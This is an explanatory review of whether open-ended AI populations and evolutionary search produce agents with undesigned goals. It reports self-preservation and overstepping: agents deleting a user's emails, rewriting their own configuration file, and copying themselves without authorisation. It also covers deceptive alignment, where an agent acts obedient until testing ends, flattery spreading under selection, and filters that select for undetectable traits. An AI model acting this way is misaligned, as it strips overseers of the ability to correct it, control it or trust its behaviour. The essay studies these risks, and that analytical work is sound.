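# Agents with undesigned goals in open-ended AI populations: the evidence, and what oversight can do

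## What open-ended populations are, and what counts as an agent's own goal

Open-ended search is a family of computational methods meant to keep producing new and varied results, without a fixed target that would end the process. The idea comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software and took biological evolution as its model. Machine-learning researchers now also use it to produce AI agents, the tasks those agents practise on and the code that trains them. Many open-ended systems hold a population, a set of agents or programs that the process copies, varies and removes over time.

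Nobody who starts such a process can list in advance the agents it will produce, so there is no specification to check each new agent against. The worry is that some agents will pursue undesigned goals, meaning ones that no designer wrote down or deliberately selected for. Judging whether that happens takes both evidence and a clear definition of "goal", because people use the word for several different things and can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

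Most machine learning is optimisation towards one stated objective, which *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls directed search. A baker who adjusts the oven temperature after each batch until the loaves stop burning is conducting a directed search, which ends once a batch meets that standard. A research laboratory's work is open-ended, because its papers raise questions that the earlier ones did not contain and no final paper would complete the work. The classic software example is Tierra, a 1991 system in which self-copying programs compete inside a shared computer memory. Its designer supplied one hand-written replicator and no task beyond surviving and copying, and parasites appeared, followed by parasites of those parasites.

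### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) also uses a laboratory as its informal example. Its definition of open-endedness has become a common reference point. A system is open-ended, from the perspective of an observer, if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. An artifact can be anything the system produces, such as a paper, a training task or a game-playing agent. The sequence is novel if there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict, and learnable if studying earlier artifacts helps the observer predict later ones. For example, a student from another laboratory finds the papers novel if some future paper would always surprise her more than the next one, and learnable if reading the earlier papers helps her predict what follows.

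To state this exactly, let $X_1, X_2, \dots$ be the artifacts in order. An observer who has seen the first $t$ of them predicts a later one, $X_T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ is the error of that prediction. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance. Novelty is then the condition

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and learnability the condition

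$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Suppose an observer who has seen ten artifacts can predict the twentieth with an average error of 3. Novelty requires that predicting some later artifact, such as the fortieth, from the same ten would give a larger error, say 5. Learnability requires that the error on the fortieth fall below 5 once the observer has seen twenty more artifacts.

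An open-ended system must be both novel and learnable. A television showing random static is learnable for a while, but once the observer has learned its statistics, no later frame is harder to predict than any other, so the static is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, each switch brings something new, but the sequence isn't learnable because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

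Whether a system counts as open-ended depends heavily on the observer. AlphaGo, the Go program that improved through self-play (training in which an agent plays against copies or relatives of itself), counts as open-ended for human experts because it kept making moves that they did not expect and could learn from. It would not count for an oracle that already knew perfect play. The classification also depends on the time span. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, produced little that was new after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues class it as open-ended only up to that point. POET is a clearer case of a population. It pairs each of many agents with its own simulated obstacle course, mutates the courses, and occasionally moves an agent from one course to another. Small mutations keep the sequence learnable, and the system keeps producing novelty until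 the agents can cross every terrain that the simulator can represent.

Hughes and colleagues concede that their learnability condition is "rather strict", since every extra artifact has to improve every prediction, and they sketch a looser version in which more history only rarely makes a prediction worse. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise a deeper objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, which is that an agent can go on generating novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose to measure the least information about an environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call the environment open-ended if some agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time. An environment with a finite set of actions doesn't qualify, because choosing one of them never takes more than a fixed amount of information. Their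 proposal is awkward for studying undesigned goals because it presupposes a reward, and nobody supplied one in a system like Tierra. The definition by novelty and learnability doesn't require a reward, and others have used it. *ROTATE* (2025) applies it to a system that trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt it for a survey of safety risks.

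Two features of the definition matter for safety. First, a system can meet it while optimising a fixed objective. Sheth and colleagues write that open-ended systems do not optimise a fixed, explicitly specified objective, yet AlphaGo optimised for winning and still meets the definition they adopt. Continuing to surprise observers and having no stated objective are therefore separate properties, and a population may have either or both. Second, a system can meet the definition without containing any agents. The two inequalities do not involve goals, so a program that drew increasingly strange but intelligible wallpaper patterns would satisfy them. Novelty does imply that someone who inspects a population today cannot foresee all of its later members. Sheth and colleagues argue from this that a certificate of good behaviour can stop being valid as the system produces more, though they note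 that the argument needs a further assumption about what people value, beyond novelty and learnability.

### Selection, fitness, policy and reward

Selection happens when some variants in a population are kept or copied more than others, whether or not anyone chose the criterion. A variant's fitness is how well it does at being kept or copied. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) notes that biologists often define fitness as the expected number of offspring. Engineers can also define it themselves. *REvolve* (2024), for example, uses a language model to write and revise reward functions, and takes people's judgements of the trained agents' behaviour as the fitness.

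An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) writes it as $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of taking action $a$ after history $h$. In practice, a neural network usually computes it. A reward function scores behaviour step by step, and the agent learns its policy from those scores during its life. Fitness, which is easily confused with reward because both rise when things go well, determines which agents and which reward functions persist.

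Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the best reward function for an agent can differ from the fitness function used to evaluate it. Their simulated agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and measured the fitness that each produced. The best one gave the agent −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it penalised thirst even though thirst was not part of the fitness function. It produced higher fitness than every reward function that tracked fitness alone. Reward functions that put too much weight on water kept the agent drinking when it should have been eating.

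The fitness function in that experiment was fixed, but in a population it usually changes, because each agent's success depends on what the others do. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when agents evolve together, their internal rewards keep evolving too, with no clear fixed point to converge to. It argues that a designer can avoid this by writing a fixed reward that always favours survival and reproduction. A population's behaviour can therefore be open-ended even when its rewards are fixed.

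### Three levels of objective

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of goals in a search. The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to get, including safety. The explicit incentives are the pressures the experimenter builds into the algorithm, such as survival, novelty or winning. The agent incentives are what the agents produced by the search in effect pursue, once those agents can themselves learn.

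In directed search, the first two closely match. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the experimenter guesses that an explicit incentive to survive, or to differ from what came before, will eventually produce something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to a regulator of an economy, who sets the rules under which others make products but does not specify the products.

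Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the levels with biological evolution, supposing for the sake of argument that someone started it to obtain beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, but humans ended up with hunger, sexual desire and other drives that served those ends in ancestral conditions. Hunger serves survival less well where food is plentiful, and Ecoffet and colleagues observe that in rich countries more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. Birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing. How well evolution models AI training is still disputed, as is the related theory of learned optimisation, which holds that training can produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach some objective. The example still makes the terms clear. It also shows why "undesigned" should not be equated with "harmful", since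 Ecoffet and colleagues count justice, creativity and love among the things people pursue because human motives diverged from reproduction.

### What makes a goal the agent's own

Behaviour is goal-directed if it changes with circumstances so as to keep bringing about the same outcome, as when an agent finds another route after its usual one is blocked. This test is a stronger answer than everyday language to the objection that software cannot have goals and that any goal belongs to the human operator. *Math for AI safety* replies to that objection that when an agent books the wrong flight, even the operator asks what it was trying to do, but this shows only that people naturally talk about agents as having goals. The behavioural test has limits, though. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that observers can always say which goal they are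 looking at, since a player trying to win a match and one trying to win it quickly may behave alike.

*AGI safety from first principles*, an essay series on risks from advanced AI, distinguishes an agent's design objectives, which people designed or selected it to do well at, from the goals the agent itself wants to achieve. The two may coincide, so a goal can be the agent's own without being undesigned. A goal is undesigned when the agent pursues it and no design objective includes it.

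People call four different things undesigned goals, but only some of them fit that description. We can imagine a population of simulated foragers that need water and live among coloured rocks.

Suppose that foragers which happen to move slowly waste less energy and leave more copies of themselves, so that after many generations the whole population is slow. Selection has favoured slowness, but no forager aims at it. None represents slowness or does anything to secure it, and one that is pushed to go faster makes no effort to slow down again. Even without selection, a group can produce an outcome that none of its agents aims at. Sheth and colleagues warn that interacting agents may settle into a harmful pattern even though each has benign incentives.

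Suppose a designer tells a forager to gather berries, and it starts guarding a spring because it cannot gather while thirsty. Guarding is an instrumental strategy, meaning behaviour that serves another goal and has no value for the agent apart from it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes instrumental goals, which are means, from terminal goals, which are ends in themselves. If thirst were removed from the simulation, the guarding should stop. The strategy may be dangerous, and the designer may not have foreseen it, but it still serves the assigned goal. Sheth and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which an agent running on the OpenClaw software began deleting its user's emails after it had compressed its working memory and lost an instruction to ask before acting. By their account, the agent was still pursuing its task, but without that safeguard.

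In a third version, the foragers inherit a reward for being near water. Mutation produced it and selection kept it, and each forager learns during its own life how to obtain it. The reward is part of the agent, and nobody wrote it. Similarly, when a language model composes a reward, no person chose its terms, although a person normally chose the fitness measure that determines which rewards survive. Such a reward is a real candidate for an undesigned goal, but this is not yet established, because an agent that learns from a reward may learn to pursue something else.

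In the last version, water in the foragers' world has always lain beside blue rocks, and a forager has learned to head for the rocks. When moved to a world where blue rocks have no water beside them, it still heads for them. Reaching blue rocks is a goal of its learned policy but appears nowhere in the reward. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. *Reward Function Design* describes one mechanism. Many agents judge their plans with a learned estimate of future reward, called a value function, and do not consult the true reward while planning. Training moves the estimate towards the true reward in familiar situations, but the two diverge in unfamiliar ones.

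Ecoffet and colleagues' term "agent incentives" covers both the inherited thirst and the learned attraction to rocks. An earlier distinction by Singh and colleagues can separate the two. In their account, a search across lifetimes finds the reward, while the agent learns within its lifetime the values that predict that reward. Anyone who assumes that every goal is the maximisation of some reward loses this distinction. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists that assumption, known as the reward hypothesis, among the field's dogmas.

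### Where a goal can sit

If an agent has a goal, some part of the system has to preserve it from one moment to the next and, in a population, pass it from parent to copy. The goal can be stored in four main places.

- Readable code. In *R^2E* (2026), a language model receives the two best reward functions found so far, recombines and mutates their parts, and returns a new one as a short program. The instructions require every part to correspond to a clear behaviour, such as approaching a target or avoiding collisions. A person can read the result line by line.
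- Evolved reward parameters. In Singh and colleagues' grid world, four numbers made up the entire reward. Other systems use more: *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) describes a small network whose inherited weights turn an agent's situation into a reward. Four numbers are easy to interpret, a network of them much less so.
- Network weights. The forager's attraction to blue rocks would sit here, spread over the many numbers that make up its policy or its value function, with no line that states it.
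- Text in a prompt or memory. An agent built on a language model may take its aims from written instructions that it can also edit. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, SOUL.md. Two weeks went by before anyone noticed the change in its behaviour.

One agent can have goals in several of these places at once, and those goals may differ. In *R^2E*, you can read the reward code used to train the network, but that only tells you what was rewarded, not what the network learned. How fast a goal can change also depends on where it is. Evolved parameters change between generations and weights change during training, but a text file can change overnight in an agent that is already running.

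## Theoretical arguments for and against undesigned goals

The usual argument that open-ended populations will produce undesigned goals starts from copying. Agents in a population differ, their copies resemble them, and some leave more copies than others, so traits that help an agent leave copies become more common. Agents that learn can rarely observe how many copies they will leave, so they come to pursue things that have usually led to or accompanied copying, which researchers call proxies. When conditions change, a proxy may no longer be linked to copying, but the agents may still pursue it.

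The part of the argument about copying is arithmetic and hard to dispute, so critics concentrate on the rest. Some doubt that AI training resembles evolution closely enough for the argument to apply, and others doubt that people who decide which AI systems to copy would let selfish ones spread.

### How quickly selection spreads a trait

Suppose a company runs a very large number of AI assistants and lets its customers choose which to copy. One assistant in a hundred opens every reply with a compliment, and so do its copies. Customers copy these assistants 5% more often than the others. The company keeps the total number constant, so each generation replaces the one before.

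Let $p_t$ be the share of flattering assistants after $t$ generations and $s$ their copying advantage. Each generation multiplies the ratio of flatterers to the rest by $1+s$, which gives

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = (1+s)^t\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

The ratio of flatterers to other assistants starts at 1 to 99. With a 5% advantage per generation, flatterers make up half the population after $\ln 99/\ln 1.05$, or about 94 generations. With a 20% advantage, this takes about 25 generations. In each case, growing from half to 99% takes the same time again. If customers made new copies every hour, even the 5% advantage would increase flatterers from 1% to half of the assistants in less than four days.

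The calculation assumes that every copy inherits the habit. If one copy in ten loses it, then while flatterers are rare, each generation multiplies their ratio to the rest by about 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, and the habit becomes less common. A trait that begins with a single agent can also die out by chance. In the standard model of random copying, this happens to a new trait with a 5% advantage about nine times in ten, before the trait is common enough for the formula to apply. The advantage is also relative, so once every assistant flatters, none gains anything by it, and customers may be no happier than at the start.

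None of this shows that flattery is a goal, because the compliment could be a fixed line that the assistant prints whatever its effect. The company could test this by filtering out compliments before they reached customers. An assistant that aimed to please people would look for another way to do it, perhaps by agreeing with them more, while an assistant with a fixed line would keep printing it. But both kinds would have spread at the same rate if customers had copied them equally often, and so would an assistant with a software bug that happened to cause as many extra copies.

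### How agents acquire proxies

An assistant can observe whether a customer thanks it, but not how many copies customers will make of it next month. Suppose some assistants inherit a reward for receiving thanks and learn during their lifetimes how to earn it. Customers tend to copy the assistants they thank, so selection keeps the reward. Earning thanks is a much better candidate for a goal than the fixed compliment, because the assistants can discover new ways to do it when the old ones fail.

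Now the company stops letting customers choose and copies the assistants that score best on an automated test. Assistants that spend time seeking thanks score lower. If 99% of assistants seek thanks and these leave 5% fewer copies than the rest, their share takes about 90 generations to fall to half. Until then, most of the population pursues a goal that the company never asked for and that selection no longer favours. The goal eventually becomes rare. Undesigned goals of this kind last only if conditions keep changing faster than selection responds, or if the goals barely reduce the number of copies an assistant leaves.

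Ecoffet and colleagues sort such mismatches into two standard categories of AI safety. A specification problem arises when a search rewards something other than what its designer wants. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt learns to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. A robustness problem arises when agents pursue something other than what the search rewards, and the difference shows once the environment changes. The imaginary company had both problems. It wanted helpful assistants but rewarded popular ones, and the assistants learned to pursue thanks. It corrected the specification problem when it replaced popularity with a better test of helpfulness, but this exposed the robustness problem.

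Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder in open-ended search because the designer controls the outcome only indirectly. The designer sets the starting rules, but the agents that finally appear also depend on many rounds of co-evolution, in which each lineage changes in response to the others, and on a long series of accidents. Even a small change to the rules may have effects that nobody could predict.

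They do not conclude that control is hopeless. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But a project to increase honey production created "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia wrecked local ecology without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. One difference is that the foxes' breeders could observe tameness in each animal and decide which ones would mate, while nobody had such control over toads in the wild.

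### Learned optimisation

An agent could also acquire its own objective through ordinary training, without any population. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) explains how, and Ecoffet and colleagues partly adapted their levels of objective from it. Training searches through possible settings of a network's weights for ones that score well. A network that scores well may itself be a search procedure, which predicts the results of possible actions and picks the action that does best by some internal standard. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal standard the mesa-objective.

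Training scores only a network's behaviour, and different internal goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent learns to escape from mazes whose exits always have a green door. An agent that plans routes to the exit and one that plans routes to green doors earn identical scores. They behave differently only in a maze that also contains a cupboard with a green door, where the agent that seeks green doors uses all its planning skill to reach the cupboard.

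On this account, varied tasks make a network more likely to develop an internal search, because it cannot store a separate response to every situation and a general procedure takes up less room. Open-ended systems keep generating new tasks, which is a reason to look for mesa-optimisers in them. However, a search takes time at every step, so training that rewards quick answers may favour rules of thumb instead.

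The most troubling case Hubinger and colleagues describe is deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimiser might understand that it is in training, care about what happens afterwards, and expect poor scores to change its objective. It would then have a reason to behave as its trainers wish until training ended. Similarly, in a population, an overseer who deleted every agent that visibly pursued the wrong goal would keep the agents with the right goal and any that concealed a wrong one.

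The argument shows how such an agent could arise, but not how often training produces one. It also covers only one route to an undesigned goal. Another is a learned preference, which might lead a forager to head for blue rocks without planning anything.

### Whether evolution is a good model of training

People who worry about undesigned goals often point to human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet humans invented contraception. AI alignment researchers Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope have argued that human evolution is a poor guide to AI training.

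In *Against Evolution as an Analogy for How Humans Will Create AGI* (2021), Byrnes objects to how the analogy matches evolution with training. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.) Evolution produced a genome, the genome builds a brain that can learn, and the learning starts afresh in every lifetime, so evolution shaped what an adult knows and wants only indirectly. In machine learning, programmers write the learning algorithm themselves, so their code corresponds to the genome and a training run corresponds to one lifetime. Little in ordinary AI development then corresponds to evolution, apart from the automated tuning of some settings. A search that resembled evolution would take an enormous amount of computation, because every candidate algorithm would need a long training run before anyone could judge it.

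Pope's *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) disputes the prediction that an AI system's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour. Part of his case is that evolution had very weak control over what individual people learned, while trainers have much finer control over what a network learns. Selection acts on the genome only once per generation, or about every 25 years. In that time a brain has nearly 800 million seconds of experience to learn from, and the genes carry almost nothing of what the brain learned. After every batch of examples, gradient descent, the standard training method, directly adjusts the weights that produce a network's behaviour.

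Pope also rejects the view that humans are like agents trained by evolution in one environment and tested in the modern one. People alive today grew up in the modern environment and learned to love ice cream by eating it. An ancient human and a modern one are therefore more like two networks that learned from different data than like one network whose goal failed to carry over to a new environment.

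These objections are strongest against ordinary training, in which a laboratory trains one network with an algorithm its engineers wrote. They are weaker against the populations in this report, because some of those have an outer search. A system that evolves reward functions or learning rules, and whose agents then learn during their own lives, has the two-level structure that Byrnes finds missing from ordinary AI development. Such searches exist, although the amount of computation they need, which Byrnes points out, has kept many of them small. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* (2026) mentions AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

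The fine control Pope describes helps only if trainers score the right behaviour in the right situations. The agent in the maze could receive perfect feedback after every attempt and still learn to seek green doors, because green doors and exits coincided in every training maze. Goal misgeneralisation therefore doesn't depend on the analogy with evolution. But Pope's argument does weaken inferences from humans about how large or common the problem will be. Evolution, with very coarse control, produced agents that departed from what it selected for, which is little evidence of how often gradient descent will do so. Ecoffet and colleagues treat evolutionary algorithms and gradient descent alike because both "share the same abstract core", but Pope's objection is a good reason to treat them separately.

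### Why a safety certificate can fail later

Suppose an overseer has good tests and uses them to certify the agents in a population. The population then goes on producing agents that the tests have never covered. Sheth and colleagues describe this problem formally. Let $A_{t'}$ be what the system produces at a later time $t'$, such as a new agent, and let $h(A_{t'})$ be the harm it does. $M_t$ stands for what the overseer can predict at time $t$, after seeing everything produced so far. The estimated risk is the average harm that the overseer expects on that basis:

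$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t].$$

The overseer accepts an agent if its estimated risk is no greater than a limit $\epsilon$. Certification fails over time if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

An agent due at $t'$ falls within the limit, but an agent due at the later time $t^*$ exceeds it. For example, suppose the limit is 0.01 serious accidents per assistant. After inspecting ten generations, the overseer expects 0.002 accidents from an assistant in generation 11, but 0.03 from one in generation 60, which will have tools that nobody has tried yet. A certificate for generation 11 is sound, but it would be a mistake to rely on it for generation 60.

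Both estimates in the inequality use the same knowledge, $M_t$, so an overseer who could calculate the later one would already know not to extend the certificate. The inequality does not describe a worse case, in which the overseer expects 0.002 accidents from generation 60 as well and is wrong. Novelty makes some later agents harder to predict, but not necessarily more harmful. The inequality therefore defines one way certification can fail, without proving that it will.

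Sheth and colleagues add that a fixed reward would at least help an overseer predict how agents will behave, because training makes high-reward behaviour more likely than low-reward behaviour. They argue that an open-ended system offers no such basis for prediction. This is true of a system that selects only for novelty or survival, but less true of self-play, where every agent is still trained to win.

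Limiting the risk from each agent also does not limit the total risk. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident, the probability of at least one accident is about 63%. If each agent's risk is close to a fixed limit above zero, a process meant never to stop will eventually produce enough agents to make an accident likely, however low the limit is.

### Breeders and ecosystems

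Repeating the tests for each new generation would help, as long as the overseer can stop the agents that fail from leaving copies. Control over copying is the main subject of *Evolvable AI*, a paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *PNAS*, April 2026). *Evolvable AI* considers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Its abstract distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans decide what counts as fitness and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

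Developers already act as breeders. The Brighter Side of News cites Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which vary the written instructions for a language model and keep those that work best. An ecosystem would arise if variants did better by spreading, taking resources or evading restrictions, whether or not anyone wanted those traits. Müller and colleagues expect selfish replication in such a setting to lead reliably to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. They base this on biology and decades of experiments with digital organisms.

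According to The Brighter Side of News, the researchers consider catastrophe less likely when humans act as breeders of AI, but they do not think breeding is safe. A figure from the paper, published with the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), compares AI development with farming. Breeders of plants and animals have selected for traits such as larger fruit or more milk, which do not help an organism escape human control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may well help a system deceive people or escape.

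The centre's release also warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape. Suppose the imaginary company deletes flattering assistants with a filter that always misses the 1% of flatterers who use a certain phrasing, and catches 90% of the others in each round. The 1% become about 9% of the surviving flatterers after one round and about half after two. The company has selected for flattery that its filter can't detect, even though no assistant was trying to avoid detection.

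Much of the harm that Müller and colleagues describe does not require goals. The rabies virus alters the behaviour of mammals that are far more intelligent than it is. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms, without aiming at anything. These cases support the claim that harmful traits can spread in an uncontrolled population. They are weaker evidence that agents in such a population will pursue goals of their own, because that would also require the agents to adjust their behaviour when something blocked them.

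The paper predicts that AI could evolve much faster than living things do. Developers can write learned improvements back into what the copies inherit, or merge the weights of two models. A language model can also propose sensible changes, whereas biological evolution relies on random mutations. However, the more intelligence goes into producing and choosing variants, the less the process resembles natural selection. Two philosophers begin their objection with this point.

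### Selection under human direction

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places evolutionary processes along several dimensions by how closely they resemble the standard Darwinian case. They argue that a process directed by intelligent planners is far from that case, and compare it to domestication.

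The comparison matters because domestication tends to produce different traits. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the docile ones, and they can select AI systems for obedience in the same way. Boudry and Friederich doubt that even ruthless commercial competition would favour selfish systems. Customers will generally prefer a product that does its task over one that looks after itself. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a popular version of the argument, makes natural selection the crucial test of whether to fear a superhuman computer. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems which reproduced and competed without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. But in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that we are further from that situation than Müller and colleagues suggest. He condensed the same arguments into a commentary for *PNAS*,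 as he recounts in *What Does AI Want?*

*Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), appeared in the journal in July 2026. In their best argument, they grant that humans are in charge but point out that breeders have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. The statistics support this. If 3,000 tests produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses, and breeders cannot select against failures they have never observed.

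This point also shows how domestication could leave room for undesigned goals. Obedience is a designed goal if breeders deliberately select for it, but they may also unknowingly select for whatever else makes a system look obedient in their tests. A capable AI system might recognise a test and act obedient until it was over, a risk that fox breeders hardly faced. Müller and colleagues argue that deception would give AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to replicate and turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem.

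Their April paper had already replied to Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication. The Brighter Side of News reports that they pointed to the decentralised use of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and pass on. Each person may choose carefully, but nobody controls the combined result. Boudry and Friederich could respond that many people who modify these models may still prefer docile systems, just as most dog owners prefer docile dogs. Theory cannot settle whether they do, because that depends on what people actually copy.

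The July reply by Müller and colleagues is less convincing about how close the danger is. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, or copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They concede that this replication did not result from evolution, but say it makes an ecosystem possible. An ecosystem would also need copies that differed, passed on their differences and competed over many generations. According to The Brighter Side of News, they acknowledged in their April paper that known agents could not fully replicate themselves and that open-ended self-improvement remained confined to test environments.

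The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This principle supports acting early but does not make the ecosystem scenario more probable. The same is true of the "Wuhan moment", a comparison the two sides dispute. KVAB (2026), a notice from the Flemish academy of sciences to which Steels belongs, uses the phrase for a point at which AI agents unintentionally endanger the world and nobody can stop them quickly. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 had evolved in wild animals, outside human control. Müller and colleagues agreed, but said they meant only that people had known the routes to such an outbreak and could have restricted them.

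Part of the disagreement persists because nobody has said how to measure whether a population of AI systems is closer to controlled breeding or to an ecosystem. Boudry can therefore class a collection of open-weight models as domestication while Müller classes the same collection as an early ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but difficult to use in governance without measurable thresholds. They want risk assessments to examine the whole system around a model for signs of a working evolutionary process.

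Even if Boudry and Friederich are right about selection, AI agents might still try to preserve themselves for another reason. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, which they set aside in their paper, self-preservation and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may pursue them whether or not it evolved. Boudry writes in Quillette that this thesis rests on contested assumptions about how thought and motivation are connected. If the thesis is right, an assistant might resist shutdown only because it could not finish its work once switched off, which would make its resistance an instrumental strategy rather than an undesigned goal.

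### When departure from the search's incentives is desirable

Ecoffet and colleagues question the assumption, common to most of these arguments, that any departure from what the search rewards is a fault. In humans, such a departure made much of what we value possible. Reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people also used it to ask where their desires came from and whether those desires were worth having, and they built cultures and institutions with other purposes. A society that relentlessly maximised reproduction would have no room for most of this. Similarly, a designer who uses survival only as a means of getting intelligent and beneficial agents would be disappointed by agents that cared only about survival.

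Agents that depart from their designed goals may adopt bad ones. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent of any ability can have any objective, however trivial. The standard illustration is a superintelligent machine that turns the planet's resources into paperclips while understanding that paperclips are unimportant. Ecoffet and colleagues grant that the thesis has fairly strong philosophical support, so they cannot assume that an agent able to reflect on its goals will improve them. They note that the prospects would be better if moral realism were true, that is, if there were objective moral facts that capable agents could discover. Philosophers still dispute moral realism, and an agent might recognise a moral fact without caring about it.

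Humans are also not impartial judges of the human example, because we are the agents that departed and so we approve of the departure. A designer who wanted humans to have as many descendants as possible would regard birth control as a serious failure. With AI, people are in the designer's position, and the goals an agent abandons might be the ones that protect them.

Whether a departure is welcome therefore depends on which incentive the agents abandon and what they pursue instead. The company would gain if its assistants lost interest in thanks and began to care whether their advice was correct, but not if they lost an inclination to let people switch them off. The same loosening of control can lead to both changes. Ecoffet and colleagues compare a society in which scientists study whatever they like and publish everything with one in which a central agency decides what they study and share.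 The free society makes far more discoveries, including better ways to build biological or nuclear weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know how much freedom would bring the most benefit for the least risk, and they suggest studying that trade-off in small artificial worlds where mistakes do little harm.

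## Digital evolution experiments with no goal but survival

Since about 1990, researchers have been building small artificial worlds like those Ecoffet and colleagues recommend. In the simplest ones, programs have no task, and only those that copy themselves before something deletes them leave descendants. Any goal such a program had would be undesigned. The experiments have produced parasites, cheats, organisms that pass tests they should fail, and parents that feed their young. These all sound like agents with aims, but they are simple enough for us to examine how they work.

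### Evolution inside a computer's memory

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer the biologist Thomas Ray built for evolving programs. Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions in a machine language Ray invented. Each program occupies its own block of memory, and the programs take short turns running. A program can write only to its own block and to a second block it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and execute its neighbours' code.

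Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It generally removes the oldest first, but programs that cause errors reach the front of the queue sooner. Tierra also flips a random bit in memory about once every 10,000 instructions executed, and miscopies one in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, which he had written to help debug the simulator. The program finds its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. After the computer has executed about 400,000 instructions, about 375 copies fill the available space and the simulator starts deleting programs.

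Ray did not score the programs, but his settings affected which ones did well. If every program gets turns of equal length, short programs have an advantage because they have less to copy. Ray could remove the advantage by giving longer programs longer turns. According to *Ecology*, a page on his website, researchers had explored ecology in detail only in communities under selection for small size.

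### Parasites in Tierra

Programs in Tierra locate code by searching for short patterns of markers. In Ray's original program, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. One flipped bit can turn 1100 into 1110. The program then calculates its length as 45 instructions and produces offspring without a copying routine.

In Tierra, a 45-instruction program cannot reproduce alone because it lacks a copying routine. When it tries to jump to one, the system searches the surrounding memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and may find the routine in a neighbour. The short program then reproduces by running its neighbour's code. It does not directly harm the neighbour, but it competes with it for space and copies itself faster. These parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

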